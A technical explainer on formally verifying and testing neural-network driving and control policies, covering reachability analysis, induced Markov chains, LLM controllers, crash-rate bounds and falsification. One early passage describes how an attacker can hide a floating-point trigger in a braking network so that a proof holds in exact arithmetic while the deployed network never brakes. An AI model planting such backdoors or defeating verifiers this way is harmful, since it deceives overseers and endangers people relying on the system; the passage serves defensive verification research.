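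Exactly enumerating the unsafe region is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as the yes-or-no question. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method, PREMAP, found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and a probabilistic one, RF-ProVe, found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. On Dubin's rejoin, a harder task, PREMAP found 78.7% in about 11 minutes and RF-ProVe found 90.1% in about one minute.

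Coverage of 90% is plenty for retraining, but a car that blocks FASTER only in the listed regions would still accelerate in the other 10%. Blocking requires a list that contains every unsafe observation, even if it also includes some safe ones. Methods for computing such lists exist, but they scale poorly to large controllers.

### Exact numbers and the running code

The running code rounds its numbers, so it can violate a property that a verifier has proved in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that an attacker can exploit this difference. They give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in exact arithmetic and in 64-bit floating point, but 0 in 32-bit floating point because that format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1.

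An attacker could use this sum to sabotage the braking network by adding 10 × (1 − t) to Q_fast, where t is the result of the sum. In exact arithmetic t is 1, so the extra term is zero and the proof that the agent always brakes still holds. On a 32-bit computer t is 0, so Q_fast rises by 10 and the agent never brakes. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden triggers of this general kind, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Some of the triggers depend on the order of operations instead of the precision.

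Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a trigger, so for a network from a trusted source it seems reasonable to ask for a proof that leaves a margin for rounding error. The braking network's margin is 0.1, while 32-bit rounding changes its values by less than a millionth. A margin offers no protection if the weights come from someone who may have tampered with them, because the sabotaged network has the same margin in exact arithmetic.

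A stronger remedy is to verify the arithmetic the controller actually uses. *TorchLean* (2026) provides a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and rules for how rounding errors build up through a network. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds can also cover the rounded result if the verifier knows which order of additions produces the most extreme value. That is hard to guarantee on parallel hardware, where the order may change between runs.

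Rounding affected the competition as well. In 2026 the organisers reran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample still earned full points if its output missed the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001, and tools that had claimed a proof on the same question lost no points. The winner settled all 50 questions in a new benchmark on adaptive cruise control, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so on at least one question a proof and a counterexample both earned full points, probably because of the tolerance rule.

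### One decision at a time

The other limit is that all the proofs above concern a single decision, and a crash usually results from several. This would be true even if computers never rounded. Suppose a verifier proves that the highway agent picks SLOWER whenever the car ahead is 40 metres away or less. The agent is travelling at 30 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and comes up behind a stationary car. It needs 90 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 40 metres, it hits the car at about 22 metres per second (80 kilometres per hour), even though every decision it made satisfied the property.

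The value of a proof about one decision therefore depends on where the property came from. Proving a property based on an engineer's guess of 40 metres guarantees little. Prebet and colleagues took their set of allowed actions from a separate proof that a car never crashes if it always chooses from that set, so they only needed to check single decisions. Without such a property, engineers have to verify the network together with a model of how the cars move between decisions.

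## What can be proved about the network and its environment together?

A controller that passes every single-decision check can still crash because it brakes too late, as in the 40-metre example, or because small errors add up. Suppose a cruise controller must match the speed of a car 30 metres ahead, and a verifier proves that sensor noise never puts its speed off by more than 0.2 metres per second. If the noise always makes it 0.2 metres per second too fast, the gap closes in two and a half minutes. The controller may correct the drift as the gap shrinks, but that depends on a series of decisions. Marzari and colleagues cite such compounding errors as a reason why robustness at every step does not guarantee safety over a long run.

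Conversely, a controller that would accelerate when 10 metres behind another car fails a single-step check, but may be safe if it never lets the gap fall below 50 metres. In both cases, safety depends on which states the car gets into. With a model of the environment, engineers can ask whether any drive that starts in a given set of states can reach an unsafe one.

### Enclosing every possible state

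Reachability analysis follows a set of states instead of a single drive. It starts with an enclosure, a set that contains every possible starting state. A network verifier bounds the controller's outputs over that set, and the analysis combines those bounds with the environment model to compute a new enclosure, containing every state the system could be in at the next decision. The procedure then repeats from there. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, no drive from the starting set can reach one in the time covered. If an enclosure does contain an unsafe state, the answer is "unknown", because enclosures usually include some states that the system can't reach.

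Here is a small example. Let x be the number of metres by which the gap to the car ahead exceeds the desired gap, so x is negative if the car is too close. The network computes u, the number of metres by which the car closes the gap before the next decision:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
u  = 0.5*h1 - 0.5*h2
new x = x - u
```

u equals 0.5x for every x, so the deviation halves at each step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within a millimetre of zero after ten steps.

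A verifier that uses plain ranges calculates that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. As in the earlier examples, it ignores how u depends on x, so it calculates that the new x lies between −1.5 and 1.5. It repeats this error at the next step, starting from the wider range.

Straight-line bounds work better here too. They show that u lies between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, so the new x lies between −0.75 and 0.75.

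| Decisions | True range of x | With straight-line bounds | With plain ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 m | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 | ±0.5 m | ±0.75 m | ±1.5 m |
| 5 | ±0.03 m | ±0.24 m | ±7.6 m |
| 10 | ±0.001 m | ±0.06 m | ±58 m |

Both methods are sound, but if the cars collide at x = −5, plain ranges cannot rule out a crash from the fourth decision onwards, even though the real car steadily approaches the desired gap. Splitting the starting range at zero would make the straight-line bounds exact.

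A similar problem, the wrapping effect, arises with two or more variables. Suppose an enclosure is a square and the dynamics rotate it by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright square around the rotated one is about 1.41 times as wide, and the next step treats its empty corners as possible states. After eight steps the true set has made a full turn, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide as it was at the start. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), early tools described sets as boxes and were badly affected by this problem. Later tools use shapes that record how the variables depend on each other. Sherlock, for example, replaces the network with a polynomial that is accurate over the current range of inputs.

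The highway agent adds another difficulty because it chooses between separate actions. The invented network from earlier switches from FASTER to SLOWER at about 40.3 metres. If the enclosure runs from 38 to 42 metres, the agent could choose either action, so the verifier has to follow both. Ten such decisions in a row can produce 1,024 branches. The verifier can merge branches to save time, but the merged enclosure also has to cover all the states between them.

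Engineers can also work backwards from the crash and compute every state that could lead to it. Manganaris and colleagues point out that this gives more information during operation, since the car can look up whether its current state is safe. One well-known version, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, treats disturbances as an opponent trying to cause the crash. It traditionally stores a value for every cell of a grid, and the highway agent's five cars would again require about 10²⁰ cells.

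### The ARCH competition

Developers compare their reachability tools each year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks.

In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 units runs a car's adaptive cruise control, making a decision every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tools must prove that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved this, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The proof covers 50 decisions in a row, which is a big advance on checking one. But it covers only a narrow set of starting situations, in which the gap is between 79 and 100 metres and each car's speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. It also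 assumes one braking command for the car ahead, so it does not cover an emergency stop.

These are some results from three of the tools:

| Task and time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | not proved |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training, 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
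| Robot navigation, robust training, 6 s | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller, 1 s | not proved | proved, 67 s | proved, 14 min |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

The choice of tool matters a lot. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. CORA, which uses curved shapes called polynomial zonotopes, finished about a hundred times faster, but it was the tool that failed on the double pendulum. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a starting region a hundred times narrower in each direction.

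Training also affects how long verification takes. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and the same task, which is to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with updates that each used a whole set of possible states instead of a single state. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. Engineers who need a closed-loop proof therefore have good reason to plan for it during training.

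The docking benchmark shows how the growth of the enclosures can prevent a proof. The spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres from its target in each direction, and a network with two layers of 256 units makes a decision once per second. Simulated runs look stable, but in CORA the "reachable set explodes over time". JuliaReach found a proof with half the range of starting velocities. The dynamics and the network are fairly simple, so Sasaki and colleagues blame the difficulty on the safety rule, a speed limit that varies nonlinearly with the distance to the target.

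Frequent decisions also make proofs harder, because each one adds some error to the enclosure. In the cart-pole benchmark, a controller balances a pole by moving a cart, and it makes a decision every 0.02 seconds. The pole has to be almost still from the eighth second to the tenth, so a proof has to cover 500 decisions. Only CORA produced a proof, after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its length. Because the set has four variables, this left less than 3% of its original volume.

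Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, is closer to the highway agent because its networks choose from a list of actions. It is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that gives the pilot one of nine advisories each second, such as "do not climb", and the pilot has some freedom in how strongly to respond. Suppose the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second. If the pilot always responds with the middle acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove that no near-collision occurs for ten seconds. If the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the other one, both tools find a near-collision. The networks are the same in both cases, so whether the system is safe depends on how the pilot responds.

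The timing of a controller's decisions can change the verification result. Three tools proved that a controller for a single pendulum meets its specification when it makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, handles only networks that react continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation.

Progress has mostly been in speed. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) notes that some tools became up to ten times faster on certain benchmarks. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes results on the same 12 benchmarks as comparable with the year before. The 2026 competition used the same benchmarks again, and the four returning tools proved and failed to prove essentially the same things as before. The main improvement was that JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

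None of these networks has more than 1,000 units or 12 inputs, whereas verifiers for single decisions can answer some questions about a network with 138 million parameters. The highway network's 512 units are within the competition's range, but it has 25 inputs, and its car shares the road with other drivers. Each proof also covers only a limited period. A proof with no time limit needs a different argument, such as one showing that the car can never leave a particular set of states.

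### Building the chain of states

Reachability analysis treats every possible event alike, however unlikely. This is too strict when no controller can prevent every crash, for example because another driver may swerve without warning. Engineers then want to know how likely a crash is. They can calculate this if they can model the system as a Markov decision process with a limited number of states.

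The model leaves the choice of action open, and the trained policy settles it. With only one action left in each state, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Engineers call it the induced Markov chain, and a program can build it as follows:

1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state from the list, feed it to the trained policy, and note the action the policy returns.
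3. Look up that action in the environment model, and add each state it can lead to, with its probability.
4. Put any new states on the list, and repeat until the list is empty.

Suppose a highway model has four states: "far", "near", "cleared" and "crash". The drive starts in "far" and ends in "cleared" or "crash". In "far", the agent chooses IDLE, which leads to "near" with probability 0.2 and to "cleared" with probability 0.8. The program adds both states and queries the agent for its action in "near". If the agent brakes, the model moves to "crash" with probability 0.01 and back to "far" with probability 0.99.

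Let p be the probability of eventually crashing from "far". The car has to reach "near" first, and from there it either crashes at once or goes back to "far" and faces the same risk again:

p = 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.99p)

This gives 0.802p = 0.002, so p is about 0.0025, or one crash in 400 drives.

If a different agent accelerates in "near", then in the model the car crashes with probability 0.3 and reaches "cleared" with probability 0.7. It never returns to "far", so the overall crash probability is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Changing the decision in this one state makes a crash 24 times as likely.

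Probabilistic model checkers, such as the program Storm, can do the same calculation for thousands of states. Engineers write the property they want to check in a notation called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express, for example, that the probability of a crash within 100 steps is below 1%.

The program adds only states that the policy can reach. If the model also allowed a lane change in "near" that led to thousands of further states, the program would add none of them to the chain unless the agent changed lanes there.

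This method needs only query access because it runs the agent during verification instead of reading its weights. The model has a finite number of states, and the program queries the agent in every reachable one. The method therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier result that a tester who can only query a controller can't rule out bad actions.

### Policies that choose at random

Some policies output a probability for each action and choose at random according to those probabilities. In the example, suppose the agent brakes in "near" with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1. The chance of crashing directly from "near" is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039, and the chance of returning to "far" is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Solving p = 0.2 × (0.039 + 0.891p) gives about 0.0095. A program that followed only the most likely action, braking, would have reported 0.0025 and missed almost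 three quarters of the risk.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker built the chain from every action the policy has a nonzero probability of choosing. They tested this on agents trained for three simple games and compared it with following only the most likely action.

| Game and property | Most likely action only | All possible actions |
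|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

In the first two games, the shortcut gave the same answer in far less time. In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, it wrongly ruled out a collision that was certain. The error is probably so large because there was no time limit. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing at every step will almost certainly crash within 10,000 steps, even if its most likely action is always safe.

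The size of the network hardly matters, since the program only uses its outputs. The Crazy Climber agent has two layers of 1,024 units, more than any controller in the ARCH competition. The number of states matters much more. Nearly all of the 1,313 seconds went into building the chain, at about 31 states per second, and checking it took negligible time.

Gross and Spieker also checked each game without any policy. This took at most two seconds but only shows what the best or worst possible player could do. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, at least one policy always gets across, while the trained agent succeeds 70% of the time. Their results also show a weakness of random policies. A policy that gives every action at least a small probability can reach almost any state, so in all three games, building the agent's chain step by step left out some of the full model's transitions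 but none of its states.

### Language models as controllers

A program can query a language model in the same way. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe a tool that turns each state into a written prompt, sends it to the model, and extracts an action from the reply. If the reply contains no valid action, the tool can use a default one. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

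They tested five small open models, none with more than about 7 billion parameters, and compared them with deep Q-networks. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes in it, and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the taxi task it must not run out of fuel, and in the stock market task it must not go bankrupt. These are some of the results:

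| Task and failure | Controller | Probability of failure | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: falls into water | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 s |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 13 s |
| | Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 0.5 s |
| | Deep Q-network | 0.18 | 14 | under 1 s |
| Taxi: runs out of fuel | Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 11 | 13 s |
| | Deep Q-network | 0 | 252 | 5 s |
| Stock market: goes bankrupt | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 691 | 678 s |
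| | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | none after 5 hours | – | – |
| | Deep Q-network | 0 | 130 | under 1 s |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is misleading because the agent never reaches the goal. Its chain has only four states, while the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. An agent that always answers UP would slide back and forth along the top row forever, and its chain would have exactly the four states and ten transitions that Gross and colleagues report. An agent can satisfy a safety property without ever reaching the goal, so engineers should also check the probability of reaching it.

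The prompts and the parser are part of what the tool verifies. In the taxi task, two of DeepSeek's replies named no valid action, so its result of never running out of fuel may be partly due to the default action. The taxi prompt also directs the model to the petrol station and doesn't mention the passenger, whereas the Q-network learned from rewards for delivering passengers. The comparison is therefore rough. Gross and colleagues say they wanted to show that such verification is feasible and didn't try to find the best prompts. The results are also weak evidence about the much larger models available today.

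Speed is a serious problem for language models. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. Larger models on faster hardware may respond sooner, but a chain with a million states would still need a million replies.

Another limit is that Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always gives the same reply. A language model's output is normally partly random, and a result for one seed does not cover the others. The method for random policies could handle this, but it needs the probability of each action, and the software they used to run the models did not provide the word probabilities needed to calculate it.

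### What the chain takes for granted

The induced chain works only for a memoryless policy, one that chooses its action from the current state alone. The frozen highway agent is memoryless because its network receives only the latest observation. A language model that keeps a record of the conversation is not, because it may respond differently the second time it reaches the same state. Engineers can still use the chain by adding the history to the state, but the number of states grows quickly. If an agent chooses among five actions and remembers its last three, there can be 125 times as many states. Marzari and colleagues consider networks with internal memory an open problem for verification, because it is hard to work out which memory contents can occur.

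The number of states is a problem even without memory. Suppose a single-lane highway model contains the agent's car and one car ahead, with 200 possible gaps between them and 40 possible speeds for each car. These 320,000 states would take about three hours at Gross and Spieker's rate for Crazy Climber. Another car with its own position and speed multiplies the number of states by 8,000, and the time rises to more than two and a half years. The policy may not reach all of these states, but the example still includes only two of the four other cars and only one lane.

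Dividing a continuous road into whole metres also limits the proof to those points. Building the chain never involves running the network at 30.5 metres, so the proof would not detect that the altered network from the earlier example accelerates there. To cover such gaps, engineers can combine the chain with reachability analysis. Gross and Spieker describe a method of this kind called MOSAIC, which Bacci and Parker introduced in 2020. It groups continuous states into regions, analyses what the network can do in each region, and builds a finite model from the results. The guarantee then covers the points between whole metres, but only for a limited number of steps. Gross and Spieker also say such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and units.

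Both the chain and reachability analysis also need an accurate model of the environment. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have mostly demonstrated reachability tools on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, because the tools rely on highly accurate models. In the four-state example, if braking in "near" actually leads to a crash with probability 0.02 instead of the modelled 0.01, the overall crash probability is 0.005, double the model checker's answer of 0.0025. That answer is exact for the model, so checking the calculation would not reveal the error.

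Engineers who are unsure of the probabilities can use ranges instead. If the chance of going from "far" to "near" lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the chance of crashing while braking lies between 0.005 and 0.02, the overall crash probability is between about 0.0006 and 0.0085. That range is wide, but it holds for every model within those limits. Someone still has to justify the limits, which is difficult when they describe how other people drive. Without any model, engineers can only run the controller many times and estimate how often it crashes.

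## What can be established by running a controller that cannot be read?

Suppose a manufacturer supplies the highway agent as a sealed unit. Engineers can feed it observations and see its actions, but they cannot read its weights, and they have no traffic model accurate enough to build an induced Markov chain. They can still run the agent in a simulator and record what happens. The recordings can show that the agent is unsafe and can give a probable upper limit on how often it fails, but they cannot prove that it never will.

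### Driving alongside a formal model

A recording is more useful if a program can check each step against a written description of what should happen. Vu and colleagues used a description in B, a language for specifying software with sets and logic. Their model has variables for the position and speed of every car, and one operation for each of the agent's five actions. Each operation has a guard that defines when the action is allowed and an effect that defines what may be true afterwards.

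The guard of FASTER, for example, requires that no car in the same lane is less than 40 metres ahead. Its effect requires that, unless the car crashes, its speed does not fall by more than 0.05 metres per second. The effect puts no limit on where the other cars go.

During a drive, the agent and the model run in step. The agent chooses an action with its own network, and the simulator produces the next observation. ProB, a tool that executes B models, then performs the operation with the same name as the action, copies the observation into the model's variables, and checks that the new state fits the operation's effect. The model can also act as a shield by using its guards to block actions.

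These checks test the simulator as well as the agent. A check that the SLOWER action never raises the speed would fail for the agents supplied with the ABZ case study, because their SLOWER action sometimes does raise it. An engineer who only counted crashes might miss this.

The model cannot be used to prove that the agent is safe, because it allows a crash after FASTER wherever the cars are. A model checker would find a crash immediately. Vu uses the model to check and count recorded drives, and leaves proofs for future work.

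The experiments used a three-lane road and preceded the ABZ case study, which they helped to inspire. Vu trained two deep Q-networks. In training, the Base agent lost one point for a collision, while the Higher Penalty agent lost two and also earned more for keeping right. Each agent drove 1,000 times for up to 60 seconds, making one decision per second, and a crash ended the drive. SimB, a simulator built on ProB, counted how many drives satisfied each property.

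The Base agent crashed in more than half of its drives. The Higher Penalty agent did better, and the group inspected the crashes it still had when driving with a shield. In almost all of them, the agent had already chosen SLOWER, but the car ahead was driving below 20 metres per second, the lowest speed the simulator's settings allowed the agent. Vu then allowed speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second, increased the reward for speed, and retrained both agents.

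These are the results without a shield:

| | Base | Higher Penalty | Base, retrained | Higher Penalty, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives without a crash | 45.4% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Average length of a drive | 38.9 s | 53.0 s | 58.1 s | 59.3 s |
| Average speed | 23.4 m/s | 21.1 m/s | 21.0 m/s | 20.7 m/s |

The reward for speed was increased because, with the new speed range alone, the agent learned to drive more slowly than the other vehicles until there were none nearby to avoid.

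ProB can also replay a single recorded drive. In one, the agent moves into the centre lane at high speed, brakes too late and hits the car in front. When ProB replays this drive with the guards switched on, it stops at LANE_LEFT, which the guards forbid. This suggests the lane change was the decision to prevent, even though the crash came later. But the replay can't show what would have happened if the agent had stayed in its lane, so engineers have to run new drives to find out.

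### How many clean runs are enough?

With a shield based on braking distances, both retrained agents completed all 1,000 drives without a crash. That does not make their crash rate zero. If an agent crashes with probability p on each drive, and the drives are independent, the probability of n drives without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

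(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 1,000 drives without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate is 0.3% per drive, because an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. Each drive lasted only one minute, so the test can't rule out an agent that crashes about once every five and a half hours, which is dangerously often.

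Bounding the chance of a crash at one in a million per drive takes about three million drives without a crash. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years of continuous driving. A simulator running 100 times faster than real time could finish in three weeks, but road tests would need a fleet of cars. A single crash would raise the bound to about 4.7/n for n drives, so the engineers would need 4.7 million drives in total.

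Small differences are also hard to detect. With a simpler shield, each retrained agent crashed once in 1,000 drives, which gives an upper bound of 0.47% instead of 0.3%, so Vu does not conclude from these two agents that the newer shield is safer.

The formula assumes that the drives are independent. Engineers can't count 1,000 drives of 60 decisions each as 60,000 separate tests, because each decision in a drive affects the situation in which the agent makes the next. Repeating a drive with the same random seed adds no evidence, since a frozen policy will do exactly the same thing again.

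Repeated attempts can also make the bound invalid. In the Düsseldorf group's workflow, engineers run the simulation, inspect the crashes, change the shield and run the simulation again. This is a sensible way to improve a system. But suppose they try 20 versions that each crash in 0.3% of drives. Each version has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 drives without a crash, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does. The engineers should test the version they choose on fresh drives and calculate the bound from those drives alone.

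The hardest requirement is that the test drives come from the right distribution. If no kind of drive is more than ten times as common on real roads as in the simulator, the real crash rate is at most ten times the simulated one, so a bound of 0.3% becomes 3%. But if the simulator never produces some kind of drive, no number of clean runs can limit the estimated risk on that kind of drive. For example, Prebet and colleagues' 1,000 clean drives supported a bound of 0.3% only for the simulator's usual starting points, not for the other starting points that led to 538 crashes.

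### Measuring the effect of a disturbance

Engineers can address part of this problem by disturbing the drives on purpose. Stark, a Java tool for analysing systems that interact with an uncertain environment, simulates a system with and without a disturbance and measures how much the results differ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a sensor overstates the gap to the car ahead by 3 metres for the first five seconds of a drive. Engineers simulate many drives with this error and many without it, and compare the distributions of the true gap at each second. They might require that the two distributions differ by at most 4 metres at any time, and by less than half a metre after 20 seconds. An agent would pass if it recovered from the error, but not if its gap kept shrinking.

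*RobTL* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2022) introduced a logic for writing such requirements. Its formulas describe the distance between two behaviours over a limited period and can specify how that distance should change over time, whereas ordinary temporal logic describes the behaviour of one system. The distances are estimated from simulations, so the checker can be wrong. According to the project's page, *the stark tool*, the checker can use either two or three truth values. The third is useful when an estimate is too close to the limit to decide whether the requirement is met.

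In *On the road again safely*, Betancourt and Castiglioni used Stark to model several versions of the ABZ highway and test how well a car's safety holds up under disturbances. The car follows an agent specified in Stark, and the other vehicles are part of its environment. They then discuss how Stark could validate agents trained by reinforcement learning, with a related logic called DisTL. The study is therefore better evidence about the method than about how safe the supplied networks are.

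A small distance doesn't by itself mean that a controller is safe. An agent that hits the car ahead with or without the sensor error also has a small distance, because the error hardly affects it. The comparison with normal drives is reassuring only if engineers already know that those drives are safe.

### Searching for failures

Random drives are an inefficient way to find rare crashes. If an agent crashes once in 100,000 drives, engineers will need about 100,000 drives on average to see one. Many of the other drives will have come close to a crash, but a crash count leaves them out. Vu's original Base agent avoided a crash in 45.4% of its drives, but kept the required distances from other cars (10 metres along the road and 2 metres across) in only 6.4%.

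A robustness score measures how close a drive came to breaking a rule. Suppose the rule is that the gap must always stay above 5 metres. If the gap is 30, 18, 7 and 12 metres at successive seconds, the margins are 25, 13, 2 and 7 metres, and the score is the smallest margin, 2. A negative score means the drive broke the rule. Engineers usually write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which attaches time limits to words like "always" and "eventually", and a program can calculate the score from the formula.

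The score is useful even when nothing goes wrong. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) uses it to estimate risk from data, with two measures from finance. With 1,000 drives, for example, the value-at-risk at the 95% level marks where the worst 50 scores begin, and the conditional value-at-risk is based on the average of those 50. The study trained four neural networks to keep a car in its lane in the CARLA driving simulator and estimated their risk for five specifications. Two controllers with no crashes can differ a lot on these measures if the worst drives of one leave a margin of 10 metres and those of the other leave only one. But 50 bad drives are a small sample, and they may not include an event that happens once in 10,000 drives.

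Falsification uses the score to search for a failure. The program runs a drive, changes something about it, such as when the car ahead brakes, and runs it again. If the score falls, the program continues from the new version. A search that accepted only lower scores could get stuck at a drive that scores lower than all similar drives but is still safe. Simulated annealing, a common method, therefore sometimes accepts a change that raises the score. If the score rises by Δ, the probability of accepting the change is e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For a rise of 2 metres, this probability is 61% at T = 4 but only 2% at T = 0.5.

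The search needs only query access to the controller and the simulator.

*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaced this kind of search with a second learning agent, which observes how the system responds and adjusts the inputs during the run. On the highway, such an agent could drive the car ahead and learn when braking is most dangerous. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (2026), Chang, Vargas and colleagues use the same idea to find complex hostile manoeuvres in various driving situations. They compare it with existing methods on how efficiently it finds failures and how varied and useful those failures are, and consider the results promising.

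A hostile driver can always cause a crash by swerving into the agent's car at the last moment, and such a crash doesn't reveal a fault in the controller. To find useful failures, engineers have to limit what the other drivers may do, or check afterwards whether a different action by the agent would have avoided the crash.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. According to the 2018 study, such a result doesn't prove there are no failures but suggests the system is correct "to some extent", which the study doesn't quantify. The formula 3/n doesn't apply, because the search chooses each drive based on earlier ones instead of drawing it from normal traffic. For the same reason, finding 50 crashes in 1,000 searches doesn't mean that the agent crashes in 5% of ordinary drives. Engineers who want both a crash rate and a list of faults need both kinds of test.

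### A cheap stand-in for the network

Falsification may need thousands of runs, and each run may involve hundreds of network evaluations. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, measured how long these evaluations take on a small steering task. A network keeps a car on a road with a canal on each side, using the car's angle to the road and its distance from the centre line. In 50 searches with an existing tool, PSY-TaLiRo, running the network took 409 of the 519 seconds.

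Their tool, Synthify, first writes a simple program that imitates the network. For the steering task, this program is a single formula:

steering = 0.207 × angle − 0.313 × distance − 0.272

Synthify finds the three numbers by making random changes to them, comparing the program's outputs with the network's, and moving the numbers in the directions that improve the match. This step also requires only queries.

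The search then runs on the formula instead of the network. When it finds a violation, Synthify repeats the run with the real network. If the network also breaks the rule, Synthify reports a failure. Otherwise, the violation is spurious, and Synthify uses that run to bring the formula closer to the network. It does this only once for each spurious violation, to avoid fitting the formula too closely to one case.

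Synthify also divides the safety rule into parts. In the steering task, the car must not turn more than 90 degrees to the left or right, or move more than 2 metres from the centre line on either side. PSY-TaLiRo kept finding violations of the two angle limits but missed violations of the two distance limits. Synthify usually works on the part with the lowest score so far, but sometimes picks a part at random.

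Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo on eight control systems. With the same number of searches, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher on average, and it finished 5.6 times faster. It took about a thirteenth of the time to find each violation, and the violations it found covered more parts of the rules. The formula's shorter running time can't explain all of these gains. In the steering task, even a network that took no time to run would have made PSY-TaLiRo only 4.7 times faster. The time per violation also depends on how many searches succeed, and Synthify chooses what to search for differently.

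The stand-in doesn't have to be accurate for this method to work. A bad formula wastes time on spurious violations and may miss real ones, but it can't produce a false report, because a violation is reported only if the real network fails too. By contrast, if engineers prove that the formula keeps the car out of the canal, they can't confirm the same result for the network by running it once.

### Extracting a policy that people can read

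Some methods try to turn the network into a readable policy that engineers can verify. The best known, VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), produces a decision tree, which is a series of questions such as "is the car ahead closer than 40 metres?" that ends in an action.

VIPER fits a tree to recordings of the network's drives, then uses the tree to control the car. It runs the network on each situation the tree reaches, adds the network's chosen actions to the examples, and fits a new tree. The extra examples are needed because the tree's small mistakes lead it into situations that the network never met. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. The choice between IDLE and FASTER hardly matters on an empty road, but it matters a lot 20 metres behind another car. These weights come from the network's action values, so a sealed unit that outputs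 only its actions would not provide them.

In the original experiments, the trees performed as well as the networks on two versions of the video game Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart. Bastani and colleagues also proved that one of the trees never loses a simplified Pong game. These were small tasks, and a proof about a tree does not automatically apply to the network it imitates.

A proof about the extracted policy also applies to the network if engineers can bound the difference between the two. Take the earlier cruise controller, where x is the deviation from the desired gap and the car corrects half of it at each decision. Suppose this rule is the extracted policy, and the network's correction is always within 0.1 metres of the rule's. The size of the next deviation is then at most 0.5|x| + 0.1. A car that starts within 1 metre of the desired gap is within 0.6 metres after one decision,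 within 0.4 after two, and eventually within about 0.2. This result is slightly weaker than the one for the simple rule, which brings the deviation towards zero.

There is no such margin for the highway agent's five separate actions, because the tree and the network either choose the same action or they don't. If they agree on 99.9% of decisions and the disagreements are spread evenly, they will still disagree at least once in about 6% of 60-second drives, and one wrong action may be enough to cause a crash.

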